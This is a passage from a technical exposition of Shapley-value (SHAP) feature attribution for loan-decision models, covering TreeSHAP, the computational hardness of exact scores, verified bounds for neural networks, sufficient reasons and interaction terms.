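The same calculation gives 0 for the other two types. But the first two types differ only in missed payments, and their risk scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model uses that feature.

The trick depends on the scores of 1 and 0 in the last column, which belong to applicants who do not exist. The interventional rule still includes these scores in its averages, where they cancel the real effect. An auditor therefore cannot take a SHAP average of 0 for a protected characteristic as proof that a model ignores it.

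Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the test becomes sound if it also covers such artificial applicants. In their extended distribution, each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of all the others. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 at every input in the support of this distribution exactly when the model does not depend on the feature there. In the example, three of the six combinations in the table never occur among applicants. In these combinations, the SHAP value of missed payments is 0.3 for no missed payments with a mortgage, −0.3 for one missed payment with a mortgage, and 0 for two missed payments without a mortgage. The average absolute value over the extended distribution is about 0.067.

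They also have a result for averages that are small but not 0. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most ε, then some model that doesn't use the feature matches the original with a mean squared error below d²ε. Their proof uses linear operators, but the idea also follows from the way in which the Shapley value divides interactions:

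1. Split the model into its average, the effects of single features and the interactions among sets of features. When the features are independent, these parts are uncorrelated.
2. The Shapley value gives feature i a share of 1/|T| of every part that involves a set T containing i. This share is at least 1/d.
3. The mean square of the feature's SHAP value is therefore at least 1/d² times the mean square of everything that involves the feature. The latter is the error from averaging the feature out of the model.
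4. The SHAP values lie between −1 and 1, so their mean square is at most their mean absolute value, ε.

In the example, the bound is 4 · 0.067, or about 0.27, and the actual error is 0.06. As the number of features grows, the same guarantee requires a smaller ε. With 20 features, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires ε to be at most 0.000025. If the lender knows that the model has no interactions among more than two features, step 2 gives a share of at least 1/2 instead of 1/20, and an ε of 0.0025 is enough.

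The change is easy to make. The user shuffles each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between columns, and runs KernelSHAP on the shuffled table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for this procedure, with an added term for the distance between KernelSHAP's output and its large-sample limit. The bound does not require KernelSHAP to be close to the exact Shapley values. They recommend the procedure as a correction for people who already use SHAP to select features, but not as a first choice, since better methods exist.

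When the average is small but not 0, the guarantee applies to the shuffled data, and the error on real applicants can be larger. If two columns are always equal and take 100 equally common values, real applicants make up 1% of the shuffled combinations. If the mean squared error is 0.001 on the shuffled data, it could then be as high as 0.1 on the real data.

A large average does not prove that a feature is needed, either. If two columns are identical and the model is f = x₁, the first column gets all the credit, but the lender could replace it with the second without changing any applicant's prediction.

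## What exact computation and proof cost

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires all 2^d sets of features, but for decision trees, software can compute them in a fraction of a second. For neural networks, certainty usually requires accepting a small model, a weaker statement or a long wait.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the sets

A decision tree sends each input through a series of feature tests to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tree is a sum with one term per leaf, equal to the leaf's prediction if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. By linearity, a program can compute attributions for each leaf separately and add them up, just as it can with the trees of a random forest. Features not tested on the way to a leaf are dummies for that leaf, so in a tree of depth 10, at most ten features matter to any one leaf.

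Ten features still have 1,024 subsets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, groups them by size instead of listing them. For each feature j on the path, let oⱼ be 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 otherwise, and let zⱼ be the share of training rows at that question that take the branch towards the leaf. If only the features in S are known, the leaf contributes its prediction multiplied by oⱼ for each known feature and by zⱼ for each unknown one. The coefficient of tᵏ in the product of the terms (zⱼ + oⱼt), multiplied by the leaf's prediction, is the sum of these contributions over all sets of k features. Shapley weights depend only on the size of a set, so eleven coefficients replace the 1,024 subsets.

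For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this reduces the computation from the order of T·L·2^d to T·L·D². An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 on 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) replaced the factor D² with D.

The score can also be written as an integral. For a leaf with prediction ν,

φᵢ = ν · (oᵢ − zᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} (zⱼ(1 − t) + oⱼt) dt.

The integrand is a polynomial, so a few Gauss points give the exact answer, as they did for Integrated Gradients on the toy risk score. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), one point for every two different features on the path is enough, so a path with ten different features needs only five points.

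### The value function inside TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP has two variants, which compute different scores. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that the path-dependent variant, described above, uses row counts stored in the tree. The interventional variant uses a set of background rows instead and depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

The path-dependent variant is meant to follow the conditional rule but does not. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six rows of data: two at (0, 0), one at (0, 1), one at (1, 0) and two at (1, 1). The tree splits on x₁ first. If we know only that x₂ = 0, then x₁ is 0 with probability 2/3. TreeSHAP uses 1/2 because it counts all six rows at the first split, including those with x₂ = 1.

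To compute the scores in this example, suppose the tree predicts 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the applicant's features are (1, 1).

| What is known | Interventional | Conditional | Path-dependent, x₁ first | Path-dependent, x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) | (5/12, 1/4) | (1/4, 5/12) |

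The trees in the last two columns make the same prediction for every input, but the principal reason changes with the order of the questions. The path-dependent variant therefore violates implementation invariance. Its scores are exact, but the value function behind them mixes the other two rules in proportions that depend on how the tree was grown. A lender should use the interventional variant.

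*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) observes that each path works like a logical AND, which gives the interventional variant a simple formula too. Take one leaf with prediction ν and one background row. Let a be the number of path features for which only the applicant's value leads to the leaf, and b the number for which only the background row's value does. A mixed input reaches the leaf only if it takes all a values from the applicant and all b from the background row. (If some feature's value leads away from the leaf in both, no mixed input reaches it.) In a random ordering, one of the a features gets the credit if it arrives after the other a − 1 and before all b, so it scores ν·(a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!. Each of the b features scores −ν·a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. The program averages these scores over the background rows. In the table's example, x₁ gets 1/2 from each row at (0, 0),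 1 from the row at (0, 1) and nothing from the rest, which averages to 1/3.

### As hard as computing an average

Van den Broeck and colleagues worked out which other models allow exact scores. They proved that when the features are independent, a fast program for computing the model's average output yields a fast program for computing the Shapley values, and vice versa.

One direction follows from completeness, because the average output is f(x) minus the sum of the scores. For the other direction, suppose a program can compute the average output for any distribution in which the features are independent.

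1. To score feature i, pick a number z > 0. Fix each of the other d − 1 features at the applicant's value with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution.
2. The average output is now a mixture of the values v(S), in which each set S has the weight z^|S|/(1 + z)^(d−1).
3. Repeating this with d different values of z gives d linear equations. The unknowns are the totals of v(S) over all sets of each size, and the equations determine them.
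4. Do this once with feature i known and once with it unknown. The differences between the totals, multiplied by the Shapley weights, add up to φᵢ.

The average output of a linear model or a decision tree is easy to compute, so their exact scores are too. Exact scores are surprisingly hard to compute for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its average output is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. If the weights are large enough, you can use the average to count the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Neural networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units include logistic regression as a special case, so their exact scores are hard to compute too.

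A lender with a logistic regression can avoid this problem by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds are a weighted sum, so the earlier formula for linear models gives the exact scores. The scores then add up to a difference in log-odds, which means less to most applicants than a difference in probability.

When features are dependent, exact scores under the conditional rule are hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for a model that returns one of its inputs, when the probabilities come from a table of data. The average output over such a table can be computed in one pass, so computing the scores is no longer equivalent in difficulty to computing averages. The result also implies that no modification of path-dependent TreeSHAP can compute exact conditional scores in polynomial time, unless a widely believed conjecture about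 hard problems is false.

### A map of easy and hard cases

Marcelo Arenas, Pablo Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* that some logical circuits also allow exact scores. "Deterministic" here means that the inputs of an OR gate are never true at the same time, so their probabilities add. It doesn't refer to repeated runs. "Decomposable" means that the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so their probabilities multiply if the features are independent.

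For example, "x₁ or x₂" is not deterministic, because both can be true. The equivalent circuit "x₁ or (not x₁ and x₂)" is deterministic, and its probability is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. A decision tree has this form too, since each input reaches only one leaf. Other functions can require enormous circuits to satisfy both properties.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the map to different value functions. With probabilities taken from a table of data, their results and those of Van den Broeck and colleagues give the following picture:

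| Model | Single-reference | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add or average | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The polynomial-time entries also hold for hidden Markov models, a much larger family of distributions in which features can depend on one another through a chain of unobserved states.

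Voting makes a difference because the majority decision is not a sum of the trees' outputs. A logical formula with m conditions can be encoded using one tree per condition, which votes 1 if the condition holds and an extra feature is switched on, plus m − 1 trees that always vote 0. A majority for 1 then requires all m conditions to hold. If the input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, the sets S cover every possible assignment, and the extra feature scores above 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete.

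*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines what makes exact computation hard for binarized neural networks, whose weights and unit outputs are all 1 or −1. Exact interventional scores are hard to compute even with a single hidden layer, but making the network narrower helps. The running time grows like R^W times a polynomial, where W is the width and R is the number of active inputs that a unit needs to switch on. With R = 5, R^W is about ten million at a width of 10 and 95 trillion at a width of 20.

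### Proved bounds for neural networks

These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by using tools that prove bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

The simplest such tool is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|, so its maximum for x between −1 and 1 is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 2, because each unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the method does not track that the two are never active together. Splitting the region at x = 0 and bounding each half separately gives the exact maximum, since only one unit can be active in each half.

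To bound a feature's score, Boetius and colleagues put all the sets that lack the feature in one group and bound the marginal contributions in that group. They then split the group into sets that contain some other feature and sets that don't, and continue with whichever group adds the most uncertainty. For debt in the toy risk score, the marginal contributions are 0 and 1, so the Shapley value lies between 0 and 1. Splitting on missed payments gives two groups of weight 1/2 with known contributions, so the score is exactly 1/2. The method saves time when all the sets in a large group have the same marginal contribution, because it never has to split that group.

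An image network for handwritten digits was such a case. Its 64 patches form more than 10¹⁹ sets, but the method found the exact scores in 34 seconds. On tabular data, it found exact scores for networks with up to 25 features, taking about five minutes for the largest. With 60 features, it took 13 seconds to find each score to within 10% of the network's output, but it failed to reach 1% within ten minutes. On three other data sets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds. The time also depended on the type of unit. For a network that classifies mushrooms, the method took 25 seconds with ReLU units and 670 seconds with tanh units, which are smooth.

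Listing all the sets was faster for up to 20 features. The tabular scores are also exact only for a value function based on 100 background rows, so the error from choosing those rows remains.

Fel and colleagues use similar bounds to define a different score in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022). They bound the worst effect on a decision when all features vary within a region, and again when one feature stays fixed. That feature's score is the difference between the two bounds. Suppose a decision stands as long as 2x₁ + x₂ does not fall by more than 0.25, and each feature can move by up to 0.1. The worst fall is 0.3, which overturns the decision. With x₁ fixed, the worst fall is 0.1, so x₁ scores 0.2. By the same calculation, x₂ scores 0.1.

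A proved bound covers the whole region, whereas random sampling can miss rare failures. But the score is the difference between two bounds, which may be loose, so it can be wrong even when both bounds are correct. For example, if the program could prove only bounds of 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, x₁ would score 0.1 instead of 0.2.

### Reasons that a solver can prove

A proof can also support a statement that gives features no scores. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features such that every input with the same values for those features gets the same decision. The set is minimal if no feature can be left out. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) calls this an abductive explanation.

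Suppose a lender accepts everyone with no missed payments, and accepts other applicants only if they have a steady job, savings and a guarantor. An applicant who meets all four conditions has two minimal sufficient reasons for acceptance. One is having no missed payments, and the other is having the job, savings and guarantor together.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual way to find such a reason:

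1. Start with all the features.
2. Pick a feature and ask a solver whether the decision could change if this feature and all those already dropped took any permitted values.
3. If it could not, drop the feature. Otherwise keep it.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

The result is always minimal, but it depends on the order in which the program tries to drop features. If it starts with missed payments, it drops them and returns the three safeguards. If it tries the safeguards first, it drops all three and returns the absence of missed payments. Both answers are proved, but an applicant would learn something quite different from each.

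The procedure requires only one solver query per feature, but each query can be hard. If a network encodes a logical formula, the solver must decide whether any assignment satisfies the formula. For a single decision tree, a program can answer each query by checking every leaf. Finding a shortest reason is harder still. Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although TreeSHAP can score the same tree in polynomial time.

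To handle larger networks, researchers have proved weaker statements. They often let the features outside the reason vary only slightly, so the proof does not cover larger changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reached networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, using models already trained to resist small changes and a definition that allows for questions the solver cannot settle. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use bounds to discard many features without trying them in a fixed order. The resulting reason may be longer than necessary, and they estimate by how much. Even so, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

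### Can an irrelevant feature get the largest score?

Sufficient reasons are also the basis of an objection to Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they argue that an irrelevant feature should score 0 and should not outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can violate this for Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables.

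For example, the lender's applicant now has a missed payment and all three safeguards, so the rule accepts her. The three safeguards are the only minimal reason for acceptance, so the missed payment is irrelevant. Let acceptance count as 1 and refusal as 0, and suppose all 16 combinations of the four features are equally likely.

If we know k of the safeguards and then learn of the missed payment, the chance of acceptance falls by ½·(1 − 1/2^(3−k)). In a random ordering, k is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the average fall is 17/64 and the missed payment's score is −17/64. By completeness and symmetry, each safeguard's score is 15/64, so the missed payment has the largest score in absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

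One response is to change the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if S is a sufficient reason, minimal or not, and 0 otherwise. The safeguards now score 1/3 each and the missed payment scores 0. In general, if adding a feature makes an insufficient set sufficient, some minimal reason must contain that feature. Adding an irrelevant feature therefore never changes v, and the dummy property gives it a score of 0. A relevant feature always scores above 0, because it completes at least one minimal reason. However, every value of v now requires a proof.

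I think the two value functions measure different things. The missed payment played no part in why the rule accepted her, but it counted against her, and the score of −17/64 correctly records that. If she had lacked a guarantor, the rule would have refused her, and the only minimal reason for the refusal would have been the missed payment together with the missing guarantor. A lender explaining that refusal would have to mention both.

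### Scores for groups of features

Another way to strengthen an explanation is to include more than one number per feature. The two rules from the discussion of paired sampling show why this might help. One rule flags applicants with all three warning signs and the other flags applicants with at least two, but for an applicant with all three, each sign scores 1/3 under both rules.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* adds a score for each pair of features. It averages

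v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the sets S without i and j, grouped by size as in the Shapley value. This measures how much more the two features contribute together than separately. The method gives half of the result to each feature, and whatever is left of the feature's Shapley value is its main effect. For trees, the program runs TreeSHAP twice per feature, once with that feature known and once with it unknown, so the cost grows by a factor of d. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the computation to groups of any size.

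Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define a whole sequence of explanations, in which the explanation of order k has a term for every group of up to k features. Order 1 is the ordinary Shapley value. Order d is the full list of weights m(T) from the proof of Shapley's theorem, which determines v completely. For the two rules, the sequence looks like this:

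| Rule | Terms | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three signs | Each single sign | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| | Each pair | – | 1/2 | 0 |
| | All three | – | – | 1 |
| At least two signs | Each single sign | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| | Each pair | – | 0 | 1 |
| | All three | – | – | −2 |

Order 2 distinguishes the rules, but its terms are still misleading. A reader would conclude that the signs don't interact under the second rule, when no sign has any effect alone. The positive pair terms and the negative three-way term cancel when the method has to combine them into pair terms. Only order 3 describes the rules correctly.

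Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the explanation of order k is exact for a generalized additive model with interactions up to order k, meaning a sum of functions that each use at most k features. Ordinary Shapley values therefore recover only models without interactions. The result depends on the value function. A function of two features cannot produce an interaction among three under the single-reference and interventional rules, but it can under the conditional rule, because knowing a third feature may change what we expect of the first two.

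The terms also depend on the baseline. For the toy risk score x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), the whole increase from the baseline (0, 0) goes to the pair term. From the baseline (1, 0), it all goes to the single-feature term for missed payments (x₂).

The number of terms grows quickly:

| Highest order | Terms with 20 features | Terms with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 166,750 |
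| All | 1,048,575 | about 10³⁰ |

Few applicants would read 210 reasons, so a lender could instead train a model without interactions, for which 20 scores are exact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* studies such models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each read one feature. Shortest sufficient reasons also take little computation to find, because the worst effect of letting several features vary is the sum of their separate worst effects. Suppose an applicant is 1 point above the threshold for acceptance, and letting each of four features vary could lower her score by at most 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 points. The first three together could lower it by at most 0.8 points, which is not enough to change the decision, so the fourth feature alone is a sufficient reason. When the features are sorted by their worst effects, the number of solver queries grows only with the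 logarithm of the number of features.
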